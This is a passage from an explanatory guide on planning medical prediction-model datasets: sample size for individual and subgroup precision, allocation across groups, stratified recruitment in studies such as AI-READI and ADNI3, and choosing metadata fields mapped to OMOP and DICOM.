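4. Calculate the information from one average patient, using the data from step 2 and the formula from step 3.
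5. Choose a sample size and calculate the interval around every person's predicted risk, then compare the intervals across subgroups. Alternatively, start from the widest acceptable interval and calculate the sample size.

The first example updates a model that predicts foot ulcers within two years in people with diabetes. It uses three yes-or-no predictors: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. An older set of rules, designed to estimate overall risk precisely and limit overfitting (learning quirks of the sample that don't recur in new patients), gives a sample size of 453. At that size, the interval around a person's predicted risk is 8 percentage points wide on average. But for people with all three warning signs, who are about 2% of the population and have a 49% risk, it runs from 28% to 70%. Narrowing everyone's interval to 10 points or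 less would take 9,126 people.

Whether the extra 8,673 people are worth enrolling depends on what doctors do with the prediction. The developers of the original model suggested preventive treatment for anyone with a risk above about 6%. Someone whose risk lies between 28% and 70% will get the treatment regardless, so 453 people are probably enough. If the treatment were costly enough to justify a threshold of 20%, people with a true risk of 13% would often have a predicted risk above it, and the researchers calculate a sample size of 1,224.

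### A published example with subgroups

For their second example, Riley and colleagues used the records of 20,413 intensive care patients in Boston to plan a model that predicts acute kidney injury. For a model with nine predictors and no information on ethnicity, the older rules require 511 patients. At that size, the average interval was 17 points wide for both White and Asian patients, although the sample would include only about 13 Asian patients.

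The researchers then added ethnicity as a predictor, which raised the minimum to 795. The table gives the results at that size, with a decision threshold of 10%. The patient numbers come from each group's share of the full dataset:

| Recorded ethnicity | Patients expected among 795 | Average width of the 95% interval | Average chance of landing on the wrong side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
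| White | 575 | 13 points | 10% |
| Unknown | 87 | 21 points | 12% |
| Black | 62 | 24 points | 13% |
| Hispanic | 28 | 29 points | 16% |
| Other | 23 | 32 points | 19% |
| Asian | 20 | 35 points | 19% |
| Everyone | 795 | 17 points | 11% |

The overall figures look acceptable because nearly three quarters of the patients are White. The difference comes mostly from the small numbers of patients in the other groups. It also comes partly from the researchers' assumption that those groups had a higher risk, since intervals are naturally wider for risks nearer 50%. They judged the concern much smaller with all 20,413 patients.

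Leaving ethnicity out makes the intervals equal, but that alone is not a reason to do so. The method measures only how much the predictions would vary between samples. If Asian patients have a different risk from White patients with the same blood tests, a model without ethnicity would give them precise but wrong predictions. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that precise risks do not guarantee equity. Whether to use ethnicity in the model is a separate decision, but including it in the calculation shows the team how large a sample it would need to find out whether the risks differ.

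The method also depends on a provisional formula that may be wrong, and it assumes an ordinary logistic regression, which adds up the contribution of each predictor. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) replaces the equation with simulation. The team simulates a large population, then draws a training set from it and builds the model it intends to use, repeating both steps a thousand times. In an example on complications of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, 456 patients gave an average interval of 25 points with logistic regression. The interval was 52 points with a random forest of deep decision trees and 88 points with gradient boosting, another method that combines many trees. The simulated risks followed a regression formula, so the flexible methods could not benefit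 from their flexibility. Even so, a team that plans to use one of them should not borrow a sample size worked out for regression.

For outcomes measured on a scale, Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2025), in the third part of *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, find a similar difference between average and individual precision. For predicting children's lung function, the older rules require 237 children, but keeping every child's interval within 0.3 litres requires 694.

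### Recruiting until the predictions settle

A team that is still recruiting can check the guesses behind all these calculations. Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025) describe how in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development*. The team builds the model after an initial batch of patients, rebuilds it after every further hundred or so, and stops when the predictions meet standards it wrote down at the start. At each check, it estimates how unstable the model is by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the patients enrolled so far, with some patients repeated and others left out, and building a model on each sample.

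The researchers tried this on the same Boston records, adding patients in random order to imitate recruitment. The advance calculation had called for 342 patients. These are the sizes at which a logistic regression with six predictors met each rule:

| Stopping rule | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Average chance of landing on the wrong side of a 10% threshold is at most 10% | 800 |
| AUC in the model's own training data is too optimistic by at most 0.02 | 900 |
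| Calibration slope is at least 0.9 (1 is ideal, and lower values mean that predictions are too extreme) | 1,100 |
| Average 95% interval is at most 10 points wide | 1,500 |
| Expected loss of clinical benefit, compared with a perfectly estimated model, is at most 0.001 | 1,600 |
| Average distance from a prediction to the far end of its interval is at most 5 points | 1,800 |

A rule counted as met only if two checks in a row satisfied it, so that a chance result in one batch could not end recruitment. A team that adopts several rules stops recruiting when it has met them all, in this case at 1,800.

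The original sample size was too low because the researchers assumed an AUC of 0.78, taken from an earlier study, when the AUC in these data was 0.67. With the correct AUC, the advance calculation would have given 994 patients. Assuming too low an AUC wastes money on collecting data from more patients than needed. If the researchers had assumed 0.60, they would have planned for 2,931 patients, but sequential checks on calibration would have let them stop at 1,100.

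Every rule in the table uses an average over all patients, so a team could meet them all while predictions for a small group were still erratic. To address this, the team could apply the same rules within each subgroup, closing recruitment for groups that have met them and continuing it for the others. Legha and colleagues did not test this approach, which would require enough patients in each subgroup at every check for the averages to be reliable.

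The approach also works better for outcomes that appear quickly. Kidney injury develops within two days, so each batch is ready to analyze almost at once. If the outcome takes five years, recruitment will be over before the first check. Patients don't arrive in random order either, so if the city hospital opens first, the predictions may become stable before any rural patient has enrolled. An ethics committee or a funder will want a maximum sample size in advance, which the calculation by Riley and colleagues can supply.

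### Dividing a fixed number of places

Most budgets fix the total, and the remaining decision is the allocation, the share of places that goes to each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error in a group as the sum of three parts:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{\,p}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{\,q}} + \delta_g$$

The first part shrinks as the number of patients in the group (n_g) grows. The second shrinks as the whole dataset (n) grows, because much of what a model learns from other patients applies to this group too. The third part, δ, stays the same however many patients the team enrols, and corresponds roughly to noise and misfit. The parameters σ and τ set how large the first two parts are, and p and q set how fast they shrink.

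Take an invented population in which a minority makes up 10%, and a study with 1,000 places. Suppose that p is 1, so that doubling a group's patients halves the first part of its error, and that this part is 1,000 / n_g percentage points in both groups. The other two parts don't depend on the allocation, so the table leaves them out:

| Allocation | Places, minority / majority | Error in the minority | Error in the majority | Gap | Average error in the population |
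|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 100 / 900 | 10.0 points | 1.1 points | 8.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Enriched | 250 / 750 | 4.0 points | 1.3 points | 2.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Balanced | 500 / 500 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 0 | 2.0 points |

A representative sample, which mirrors the population, is not the best choice here even for someone who cares only about the average patient. In a sample of 100 and 900, moving one place from the majority to the minority lowers the minority's error by about 0.1 points and raises the majority's by about 0.001. The majority is nine times as large, but the exchange still brings nine times as much benefit as harm. The gains run out when the minority has 25% of the places. Rolf and colleagues prove the general rule, in which each group's best share is proportional to

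$$(\text{population share} \times \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$$

With p = 1 and equal σ, each group's share of the sample is proportional to the square root of its population share. For groups that make up 10% and 90% of the population, the square roots are 0.316 and 0.949, so the smaller group gets 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949) = 25% of the sample.

Raising the minority's share from 25% to 50% lowers its error by 2 points and raises the majority's by 0.7, which closes the gap but increases the average error. The team can't use statistics to settle whether that is a good trade. If it has agreed a minimum performance for every group, it can check whether the minority already meets it with 25% of the places, and raise the share only if it doesn't. Equal group sizes don't guarantee equal error. If σ² were twice as large in the minority, perhaps because its disease looks more varied, the minority would need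 two thirds of the places to equalize error, and 32% to minimize average error.

The figure of 25% also depends on p, which in practice is often much lower than 1. Rolf and colleagues fitted their model to five datasets and got values between 0.02 and 0.54. The only medical dataset contained photographs of skin lesions, and the task was to recognise malignant ones. For patients aged 55 and over, p was 0.20, so doubling their number would cut the error for that group by about 13%. At that value of p, the allocation with the lowest average error gives a 10% minority only 14% of the places. The researchers warn against reading much into individual estimates, because quite different values fit the data almost equally well.

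Their experiments support the more modest conclusion that a team can usually move some way from a representative sample towards a balanced one with little loss of accuracy for the whole population. When they varied the groups' shares but kept the total fixed, overall accuracy barely changed over a wide middle range, while accuracy within each group could change a lot. On the skin images, the overall result became clearly worse only when patients aged 55 and over supplied less than about a fifth of the training data. The size of the smaller group's gain is less certain, and some experiments have found that allocation made no difference.

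A pilot can help a team choose how to allocate its sample, but the recommendation may be imprecise. Rolf and colleagues fitted their model to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, then used it to find the allocation that would minimise error on the worse-served genre in a larger collection. This allocation did better than both the representative and the balanced ones. But when they repeated the exercise with ten different pilots, the recommended share of one genre in a new collection of 20,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 14%. Few medical pilots have 5,000 patients, so a clinical team should treat such a recommendation as a rough guide.

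The three allocations suit different purposes. A representative sample shows, without weighting, how often the model will flag people in the clinic. A balanced sample gives the most precise comparison between groups for a given total sample size. AI-READI, the American diabetes project, chose a balanced sample for ethnicity, sex and stage of diabetes. An enriched sample usually gives the most accurate model on average. A team can use different allocations for training and testing.

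### When characteristics cross

A model may work well for women and for older people but badly for older women, so a team may want sample size targets for combinations of characteristics. Each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, three age bands and four ethnic groups make 24 combinations, and splitting these across four hospitals makes 96. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups from six characteristics that matter in European discrimination law, before adding age.

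With 4,800 people spread evenly over 24 cells, each cell has 200 people and, at 10% prevalence, 20 cases. That is enough to measure a sensitivity of 85% to within 16 percentage points. Without stratification, if an ethnic group is 8% of the sample, half of its members are women and 15% of those women are over 75, the cell for women over 75 in that group has only 29 people and about three cases. Measuring sensitivity to within 5 points in all 24 cells would take 47,040 people. With 24 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, at least one cell would probably appear to have worse performance by chance alone.

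Some ways of judging fairness reward a team for leaving such cells small. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise an earlier rule that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data. Under that rule, a gap of 70 points in a group that makes up 1% of the data counts as 0.7 points, and recruiting more people from the group makes the model look less fair. Like Matos and colleagues, they prefer a minimum standard for every group, and they describe two ways to test it:

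- The optimist assumes that the model meets the standard until the data show otherwise. With a minimum sensitivity of 80%, a cell of 20 cases in which the model detects only 65% would still pass, since the upper end of its interval is about 82%.
- The pessimist assumes that the model falls short until the data show otherwise. A cell of 20 cases with a measured sensitivity of 85% would fail, since the lower end of its interval is about 72%. With 196 cases and the same sensitivity it would pass, at 81%.

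Only the pessimist's test gives a team a reason to recruit more people from a small cell, but no affordable study would pass it in all 24 cells. A practical plan sets full targets for single characteristics, adds two or three combinations where clinicians or earlier studies give a specific reason to expect trouble, and sets a minimum of perhaps 50 people for each of the others. Fifty people are too few to measure anything well but enough to reveal a total failure, and later studies could pool the data.

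### Fitting both needs into one budget

Suppose a team can afford to enroll 6,000 people, 10% of whom have the condition, and wants to serve a majority group and a minority group that makes up a tenth of the population. Measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 1,960 people from each group, which leaves 2,080 for training. If a quarter of those 2,080 come from the minority group, that group makes up 520 people in training and 2,480 in the whole study, or 41% of participants.

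If the team accepts a margin of 7 points, the test set takes 1,000 people from each group, and 4,000 remain for training, 1,000 of them from the minority. With p = 1, nearly doubling the minority's training data would almost halve the part of its error that depends on its own numbers. With p = 0.2, as for the older patients in the skin images, it would cut that part by only about 12%, and the team might do better to keep the larger test set. A learning curve from a pilot or a similar dataset gives at least a rough estimate of p.

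## Recruiting to stratified targets

A team meets its target for a subgroup only when enough people from that subgroup have answered an invitation, attended the visit and provided usable data. AI-READI, the American diabetes project that chose a balanced sample, is a useful example because the team has published its design, its staff manual and a count of its early participants.

### What AI-READI planned

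*Cross-sectional design and protocol for Artificial Intelligence Ready and Equitable Atlas* (Owsley, Matthies and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that collects eye scans, blood tests, questionnaires and ten days of home sensor readings for other researchers to train models on. The project planned to enrol 4,000 people aged 40 or over, in equal numbers by ethnic group, stage of diabetes and sex. The four stages are no diabetes; prediabetes or diabetes controlled by lifestyle; diabetes treated with tablets or injections other than insulin; and diabetes treated with insulin. UW Medicine's *Flagship AI-ready dataset released in type 2 diabetes study* gives round targets of 1,000 people from each ethnic group (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and 1,000 at each stage. Combining the three characteristics gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 cells, each with 4,000 / 32 = 125 people.

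Recruiting enough people for each combination of ethnicity and diabetes stage is much harder than reaching the total for each ethnicity and each stage. A study could enrol 1,000 people from each ethnic group and 1,000 at each stage even if every Asian participant were healthy and every Hispanic participant took insulin. Researchers could not then separate the effects of ethnicity from those of diabetes.

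FAIR Data Innovations Hub's *Version 3 of the AI-READI Dataset is Released* (2025) describes the balancing as making the data "population-representative", which confuses a balanced sample with a representative one. Owsley and colleagues chose groups of equal size rather than matching the proportions of the US population, so anyone who wants overall figures for American adults has to weight the data first.

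### Invitations in waves

Staff at three health systems, in Birmingham (Alabama), San Diego and Seattle, search health records for patients aged 40 or over who had a medical visit between 2020 and 2025. They use diagnosis codes to sort these patients by diabetes status, then invite them in waves, by letter and email. The invitation leads to a website where people can check whether they are eligible, give consent and fill in questionnaires. Anyone without internet access can phone instead.

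The team can't know in advance how many people in each group will accept an invitation. Under the 2025 design, it therefore checked who had enrolled before choosing each new wave, and invited more people from groups that were behind their targets and fewer from groups that were ahead. Small waves also leave the coordinators time to answer everyone who shows interest.

Every site recruits from every group, in proportions that depend on the local population. This speeds up recruitment but leaves ethnicity somewhat correlated with site, so a gap between ethnic groups could be partly due to differences between sites.

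*A Manual of Procedures for the Generation of the AI-Ready and Exploratory* (Matthies, Edberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that ran from July to November 2023, before formal collection began that December. Each coordinator first had to carry out every test on at least three practice volunteers. The pilot started with ten participants per site, to reveal what needed changing in the protocol, and then added 20 more. Under the manual, a site that averages fewer than eight participants a week gets an alert and advice. Each site has to enrol about 1,300 people over three years, or 8.3 a week, so the alert comes almost as soon as a site falls behind. However, the alert is based on total enrolment, so a site could avoid it every week with some cells nearly empty.

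Participants must speak and read English, so the team does not have to translate its many questionnaires. But this requirement excludes some of the Hispanic and Asian patients the balanced design was meant to include, probably those whose care differs most from that of other patients.

### Early enrolment against the targets

The latest breakdown by group appears to be the datasheet from AI-READI (2024), which covers the 1,067 people enrolled by 31 July 2024. The last column of this table shows what share of the remaining 2,933 places each group would have needed to reach its original target:

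| Group | Enrolled | Share so far | Target share | Share needed from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 224 | 21% | 25% | 26% |
| Asian | 247 | 23% | 25% | 26% |
| Black | 291 | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| White | 305 | 29% | 25% | 24% |
| No diabetes | 380 | 36% | 25% | 21% |
| Prediabetes or lifestyle-controlled | 234 | 22% | 25% | 26% |
| Tablets or non-insulin injections | 311 | 29% | 25% | 23% |
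| Insulin | 140 | 13% | 25% | 29% |
| Women | 605 | 57% | 50% | 48% |
| Men | 462 | 43% | 50% | 52% |

The ethnic mix was already close to the plan, which is unusual for a diabetes dataset. *Glucose-ML* (2025), a collection of diabetes datasets, includes two that are 87% and 89% White. Hispanic participants were the smallest group. The English requirement may be one reason, but the counts alone can't confirm it.

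People on insulin were at about half their target, and their share of new participants would have had to more than double to reach it. The datasheet reports totals for each characteristic separately, so the counts in the 32 cells have to be estimated. If ethnicity, stage and sex were unrelated among participants, there would have been about 13 Hispanic men on insulin and 62 White women without diabetes, compared with 33 people in each cell if participants were spread evenly.

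The team's data split made the shortage worse for training. The validation and test sets held 320 people, with equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex and about 40 people from each stage in each set. They included 82 of the 140 people on insulin, which left 58 for training, or 8% of the 747 training participants. Balancing the validation and test sets can leave the training set quite unbalanced until the study recruits enough people from the rarest groups.

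Enrolment has since grown. AI-READI's third release, in December 2025, covered 2,280 people, and by January 2026 its home page reported more than 3,140 completed visits. Outsiders can't update the table because the public data leave out sex and ethnicity, as *A Multimodal Type 2 Diabetes Registry on DHIS2* (Purkayastha, Perumbilly and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### The targets change

The 2026 manual keeps the total of 4,000 and the equal numbers at each stage of diabetes, and adds a target of approximately equal numbers from each site. It no longer sets a target for ethnic groups, but Matthies and colleagues write that the study will "encourage enrollment of several race/ethnicities" and approximately equal numbers of men and women. The make-up of each wave now depends on stage and site. The screening questionnaire still asks about sex and ethnicity, so the team can monitor both.

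The project also replaced "Equitable" with "Exploratory" in its name, which is now "Artificial Intelligence Ready and Exploratory Atlas for Diabetes Insights". Retinal Physician's *AI-READI a multimodal data set for diabetic eye research* used the new name in June 2025, but the FAIR Data Innovations Hub, a project partner, was still using the old one that December. On an early version of its home page, AI-READI promised balance by severity, ethnicity and sex, while the January 2026 version mentions only severity. UC San Diego's trial listing, *AI Ready and Exploratory Atlas for Diabetes Insights*, uses the new name but still describes a cohort balanced on all three.

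The consortium does not appear to have published a reason for either change. In January 2026, its home page carried a notice that the site was under review "in compliance with Administration directives", but the notice does not mention the name or the targets. The same notice appears on the website of CFDE, another data programme of the US National Institutes of Health.

The effect of the change on the data is easier to work out. If the mix of mid-2024 had lasted until the end, the dataset would include about 840 Hispanic and 930 Asian participants, not far short of 1,000 each. But that mix came from waves that the team adjusted by ethnicity. Diabetes is also more common among Black and Hispanic adults in the United States than among White adults. In a study that balances only by stage, Black and Hispanic participants will therefore tend to be overrepresented among people with diabetes, and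 White participants among people without it, which will make ethnicity and diabetes harder to separate. Anyone planning to compare ethnic groups in the final dataset should first ask the team for the counts in all 32 cells.

### Who volunteers

Meeting the recruitment target for each group doesn't guarantee that the people recruited are typical of that group. Owsley and colleagues acknowledge volunteer bias, the tendency of people who agree to take part in research to differ from those who don't. Their participants spend two and a half to four hours at a single visit, then wear two sensors and keep a third at home for ten days. People who can do that may be healthier, better off or more interested in their health than other patients of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

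A team can measure part of this bias if it knows something about the people who refused. *Type 1 diabetes stigma*, a British survey, invited 4,217 people, of whom 380 (9%) took part. The researchers could compare people who responded with people who didn't in the larger of the two groups they had invited. Women responded more often than men, but the share of people from minority ethnic groups was similar among those who responded and those who didn't. The comparison covered only sex and ethnicity, not education, and 70% of the final sample had been to university.

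AI-READI has two sources of such information. Its staff ask people why they declined and record the answers. They also keep the questionnaires of people who filled them in at home but never came to the clinic, so researchers can compare their income, education and health with those of people who attended. Neither source covers the people who never opened the letter, who are probably the majority.

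### What outreach changed in an Alzheimer's study

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running American study, had enrolled mostly White participants. In 2020 a task force in its third phase, ADNI3, set out to change this at 13 sites. Okonkwo, Rivera Mindt and colleagues (2024), in *A Protocol for the Inclusion of Minoritized Persons in Alzheimer Disease Research*, describe six components:

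- an external advisory board;
- changes to the study protocol;
- a shorter online form to check eligibility;
- the choice of 13 sites that would work closely with local communities;
- outreach, both in person by the sites and through central advertising on social media;
- a partnership board that includes lay members of the community, set up near the end.

The 13 sites' figures from before and during the effort look very different:

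| | June 2017 to March 2020 | During the effort, to July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened per month | About 7 | About 8 |
| Share of them from under-represented groups | 21% | 88% |
| Share of those whom screening then excluded | 26% | 16% |
| Black participants enrolled | 10 of 165 | 55 of 91 |
| Latino participants enrolled | 13 of 165 | 22 of 91 |
| White participants enrolled | 129 of 165 | 5 of 91 |
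| Enrolments per month from under-represented groups | 1.11 | 4.08 |

The rate of enrolment from under-represented groups nearly quadrupled. The sites screened hardly any more people in total, so most of the change was in who filled the places. Okonkwo and colleagues did not record whether the sites kept up their previous recruitment alongside the new outreach, so it is unclear how much of the change came from better outreach and how much from sites no longer seeking White participants. This may not matter much to a team with a fixed number of places, which wants to redirect places anyway.

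Local outreach enrolled about three times as many people as social media advertising. Presentations at senior centres, health fairs, local radio and similar efforts led to 100 screening visits and 73 enrolments. The social media campaign spent $124,732 on advertisements, which 795,715 people saw. Of these, 2,079 completed the eligibility form, 1,289 appeared eligible, 41 came for screening and 23 enrolled. That is about $5,400 in advertising per participant, before the costs of the marketing agency and staff. Nobody recorded what the local outreach cost, so the costs can't be compared.

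Of the 1,289 people who responded to the study's advertisements and appeared eligible, only 41 reached a clinic. Okonkwo and colleagues suggest that sites lacked the staff to call everyone and that some referrals went to the email addresses of former staff. Before paying for advertisements, a team should make sure that someone will phone the people who respond.

The new participants were not typical of their communities either. More than 90% had over 12 years of education. All the materials were in English, which may have limited the number of Latino participants. The new participants were also younger than those enrolled earlier, with a median age of 65.6 against 71.8. Nearly all the White participants joined in the earlier period, so ethnicity in the combined data is correlated with both age and enrolment date, and comparisons between ethnic groups have to account for both.

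An experiment would give better evidence on outreach. The TOTAL project, run by Stanford and Morehouse medical schools, randomly assigned clinical trials to one of four ways of recruiting: a community ambassador, social media advertisements, registries of volunteers, or the trial's usual methods. *Diverse recruitment for clinical trials* (Cruz, Yuthok and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with the trial staff. The staff valued having an outside team to help with recruitment, and some trials with an ambassador enrolled more Asian Americans. Sites that relied on referrals from doctors often ran out of patients to ask. Staff also named barriers that recruiters couldn't remove, including strict eligibility criteria and a lack of materials in other languages. The interviews record impressions and don't show which method enrolled the most people.

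### Checking a repository against the population

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), an American repository that began with COVID-19, collects scans that hospitals have already taken instead of recruiting patients. It aims to mirror the population, and by 2023 it held more than 150,000 imaging studies. According to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023), it tracks the diversity of its data and seeks contributions from rural hospitals, community hospitals and smaller health systems. Since it cannot choose individual patients, its main way to correct an imbalance is to choose which hospitals to approach next.

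Whether a dataset looks representative depends on the population it is compared with. Census figures would show whether a repository of COVID-19 scans resembles the country, while figures for people who caught the disease would show whether it resembles the patients a model would be used on. These two populations differ if some groups were infected more often. Neither would match the people who had a scan, since getting one also depends on access to a hospital.

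Missing records can undermine the comparison. Yang, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Different Populations Fairly Represented in Single-Cell Omic Atlases?*, checked the Human Cell Atlas, a collection of 10,125 tissue samples, of which 70% had no recorded ancestry. Among the 3,043 samples that did, 56.5% were European, compared with 9.4% of the world's population. The researchers then asked how far the missing samples could change that result. If none of them were European, the share would be

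$$\frac{0.565 \times 3{,}043}{10{,}125} \approx 17\%$$

which is still well above 9.4%, so the atlas has too many European samples whatever the missing records would show. The same calculation is inconclusive for Asian samples. Their share could be anywhere from 6% to 76%, a range that includes the 59% of the world's population who live in Asia. A team can make this calculation in a few minutes, and it shows whether finding the missing records is worth the effort.

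### Quotas, soft targets and full cells

A quota closes enrolment for a cell once it is full. A soft target affects only whom the team invites next, so a cell can end up above or below it. AI-READI used soft targets. New IDEAS, an American study of brain scans in people with memory problems, combined minimums with a cap. It planned to enrol 7,000 people, with at least 2,000 Black participants, at least 2,000 Latino participants and at most 3,000 others (Bolton, Dilworth‐Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *Differences in amyloid PET positivity based on ethnoracial group and social determinants*). When enrolment of the third group got ahead, the study paused it and used the time to add community outreach, help with travel, Spanish-language materials and support for local sites.

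The study ended early, in March 2024, before reaching its targets. The final analysis included 1,248 Black participants (62% of the minimum), 1,166 Latino participants (58%) and 3,343 others, which is above the cap. Even so, 52% of participants were White with no Black or Latino identity, compared with 88% White in the earlier IDEAS study. The study ended early partly because insurers refused to pay for more and more of the scans, especially for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of American public insurance for older people. About 40% of the Black and Latino participants had such a plan, against 20% of the others, so the refusals probably had more effect on the groups that were already short of their targets.

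Because a study can always stop early, it is safer to keep the mix close to plan throughout than to catch up at the end. One workable rule is that no cell may fill more than half of its places until every cell has filled a quarter. This slows recruitment in the fast groups, so coordinators may sit idle, and the total may fall short if the slow groups never catch up. Soft targets suit a study mainly for training a model, where a few more or fewer people in a cell hardly matter, but quotas are better for a test set because the precision for each subgroup depends on reaching a stated number.

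The team should stop inviting people before a cell is full, because people who already have appointments will fill some of the remaining places. Suppose a cell has 125 places, 100 people have finished, 31 have appointments, and about 80% of people with appointments go on to finish. About 25 more people should finish, so the team can stop inviting. It should still see everyone who has an appointment, even if the cell ends up with a few too many.

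Some cells have too few eligible patients to fill. If the three health systems have only 1,500 eligible patients in a cell and 5% take part, the cell will end with 75 people even if the team invites everyone. If the team counts eligible patients in the records before recruitment starts, it can find these shortfalls in time to add a site. The protocol should also set a date after which the team may transfer unfilled places to other cells, so that nobody makes that decision under pressure in the last month.

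### Payment, travel and the length of visits

AI-READI pays participants $200 by gift card, and each site provides free parking near the clinic. Participants receive the payment only after returning the three home devices, although they still get it if the parcel is lost in the post or if they try a test and cannot complete it. Paying at the end encourages people to return the devices, but people with little money have to cover their travel and lost wages first. Paying part of the sum at the visit and the rest when the devices are returned would help. Parking helps only people who drive, so a team recruiting older or poorer patients may need to book taxis or pay fares in advance.

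Opening hours also exclude people, sometimes for reasons unrelated to patients. AI-READI's appointments are mostly on weekdays between about 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Sites may schedule visits on Fridays and Saturdays only if they have arranged for blood samples to reach a laboratory in Alabama on Monday morning. A team that wants to enrol people with jobs should ask its laboratory about weekend deliveries while writing the contract.

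The visit is harder to shorten because each test has its supporters. Researchers in the Spanish project on diseases of ageing shortened their protocols only after participants found them too demanding. AI-READI saves clinic time by having people consent and fill in questionnaires at home. But those who can't or won't do this online have a longer visit, and they may well be the people who are already hardest to recruit. Completing the questionnaires by phone would spread the burden more evenly. A team can also give its longest tests to only a random subset of participants, if the subset includes enough people from each subgroup.

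### Tracking dropout by group

A study loses people at every step between the invitation and the finished record, and a total at the end can't show where. One trial of treatments for bipolar depression, *Open-label randomised controlled trial of aripiprazole/sertraline combination in comparison with quetiapine*, plans to compare age, gender, ethnicity and deprivation at each step, from the click on an advertisement to completion. Here is what such a record might look like for two invented groups:

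| Step | Group A | Group B | Kept from the previous step, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Replied | 120 | 60 | 12% / 6% |
| Passed screening and consented | 90 | 45 | 75% / 75% |
| Attended the visit | 80 | 28 | 89% / 62% |
| Left usable data | 74 | 20 | 93% / 71% |

The eligibility rules affect the two groups alike, so relaxing them would not narrow the difference. People in group B reply half as often, which suggests a problem with the invitation or with trust. Many more of them also drop out around the visit, which suggests a problem with travel, working hours or the burden of the tests. Filling a cell of 125 takes about 1,700 invitations in group A and 6,250 in group B. If group B's attendance rose to group A's 89%, filling its cell would take about 4,400 invitations.

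If the team instead sent the extra letters and changed nothing else, it would fill the cell with the minority of group B who could manage the visit as it was. A model tested on them might look fairer than it is.

Studies continue to lose participants after the visit. *GluMind* (2025), a model that forecasts blood sugar, used AI-READI's release of 1,067 people but excluded those with missing data, leaving 896. Compared with the datasheet's counts, this excluded 15% of people without diabetes, 12% of those with prediabetes or lifestyle-controlled diabetes, 17% of those on tablets or non-insulin injections, and 23% of those on insulin. The insulin group, already the smallest, fell from 140 to 108. Some of the difference between groups may be chance, and a model that needs other measurements would exclude other people. A team can allow for such losses by setting its targets as numbers of complete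 records. If it expects to lose 23% of a group, it has to enrol 163 people to finish with 125.

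## Deciding which metadata to record

To meet recruitment targets for subgroups, staff have to ask participants which subgroups they belong to. The answers are useful later only if the dataset includes them with each participant's scans and results. Without them, a team can calculate a model's overall accuracy, but it can't measure gaps between groups or give a neglected group more weight in training.

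Collecting missing answers later is slow and rarely complete. Suppose a study enrols 2,000 people without recording what language they speak at home. Asking would have taken 20 seconds per visit, or about 11 hours in all. Phoning everyone a year later might take 15 minutes per person, including failed calls, or 500 hours in all. If 70% respond, the answer is still missing for 600 people, who are more likely than the others to have moved, fallen ill or died.

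Mackenzie, Halling-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Technical specification of a framework for the collection of clinical images*, explain that most hospital archives keep only the processed version of an X-ray and discard the unprocessed one to save storage. Processing permanently breaks the link between the pixel values and the physics of the exposure. A team that may later want to study the effect of processing has to arrange, before the first scan, to keep the unprocessed images.

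### A schema for a chest X-ray collection

A metadata schema lists the fields to record and the values that each may take. This invented one is for a team collecting X-rays at three hospitals to train a model that detects enlarged hearts:

| Field | Permitted values | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex at birth; gender as a separate question | Female, male, intersex; woman, man, another (free text); declined | More missed cases in women |
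| Ethnicity | National census list, with several answers allowed; another (free text); declined | Poor accuracy in a small group |
| Age | Years, on the day of the scan | Controls younger than patients |
| Occupation | Standard list, plus homemaker, retired, unemployed and another (free text) | A risk from work mistaken for an effect of sex |
| Source of each answer above | Patient, relative, staff member, older record, software | A gap blurred by wrong guesses |
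| Site | Code for hospital and department | A model that recognises the hospital |
| Device | Make, model, software version | Accuracy that drops after an update |
| Settings | Front-to-back, back-to-front or side view; exposure | Hearts that look larger in one view |
| Objects in the image | Pacemaker, tube, other, none | A pacemaker treated as a sign of disease |
| Labeller | Code for the person; profession; whether they saw a model's output | One labeller who misses more cases in women |
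| Reason for a missing value | Not asked, declined, not known, device failed, test not ordered | Tests that doctors order less often for one group |
| Date | Day of each scan, answer and label | A change in equipment or practice |

The team can probably drop a field, and shorten the visit, if nobody can name a failure that the field could help detect. The technical fields are the easiest to record because the scanner writes most of them into the image file.

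Teams often forget to record why a value is missing, and a blank cell doesn't show the reason. Suppose a blood test is missing for 5% of group A and 15% of group B. If patients in group B declined the test, the team may need to explain it better. If the machine at their clinic broke down, the clinic needs a new one. If doctors didn't order the test, the missing results are a sign of unequal care, and a model may learn from them.

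### Fitting the schema to OMOP and DICOM

Two shared standards can store most of these fields. In OMOP, a common format for health records, every hospital uses the same tables, including a Person table with one row per patient. DICOM is the format in which scanners save images, and each file has a header of standard fields.

| Information | Place in OMOP | Place in DICOM |
|---|---|---|
| Sex at birth | Person table, in a field named "gender" | Image header |
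| Gender | Observation table | Optional header fields |
| Ethnicity | Person table, split into "race" and "ethnicity" | Image header, several values allowed |
| Source of an answer; reason for a missing value | Separate entries in the Observation table | No obvious place |
| Site | Visit table | Image header |
| Device, software and view | Little room | Image header |
| Labeller | Provider field of the entry that holds the label | A separate file |
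| Date | Every entry | Image header |

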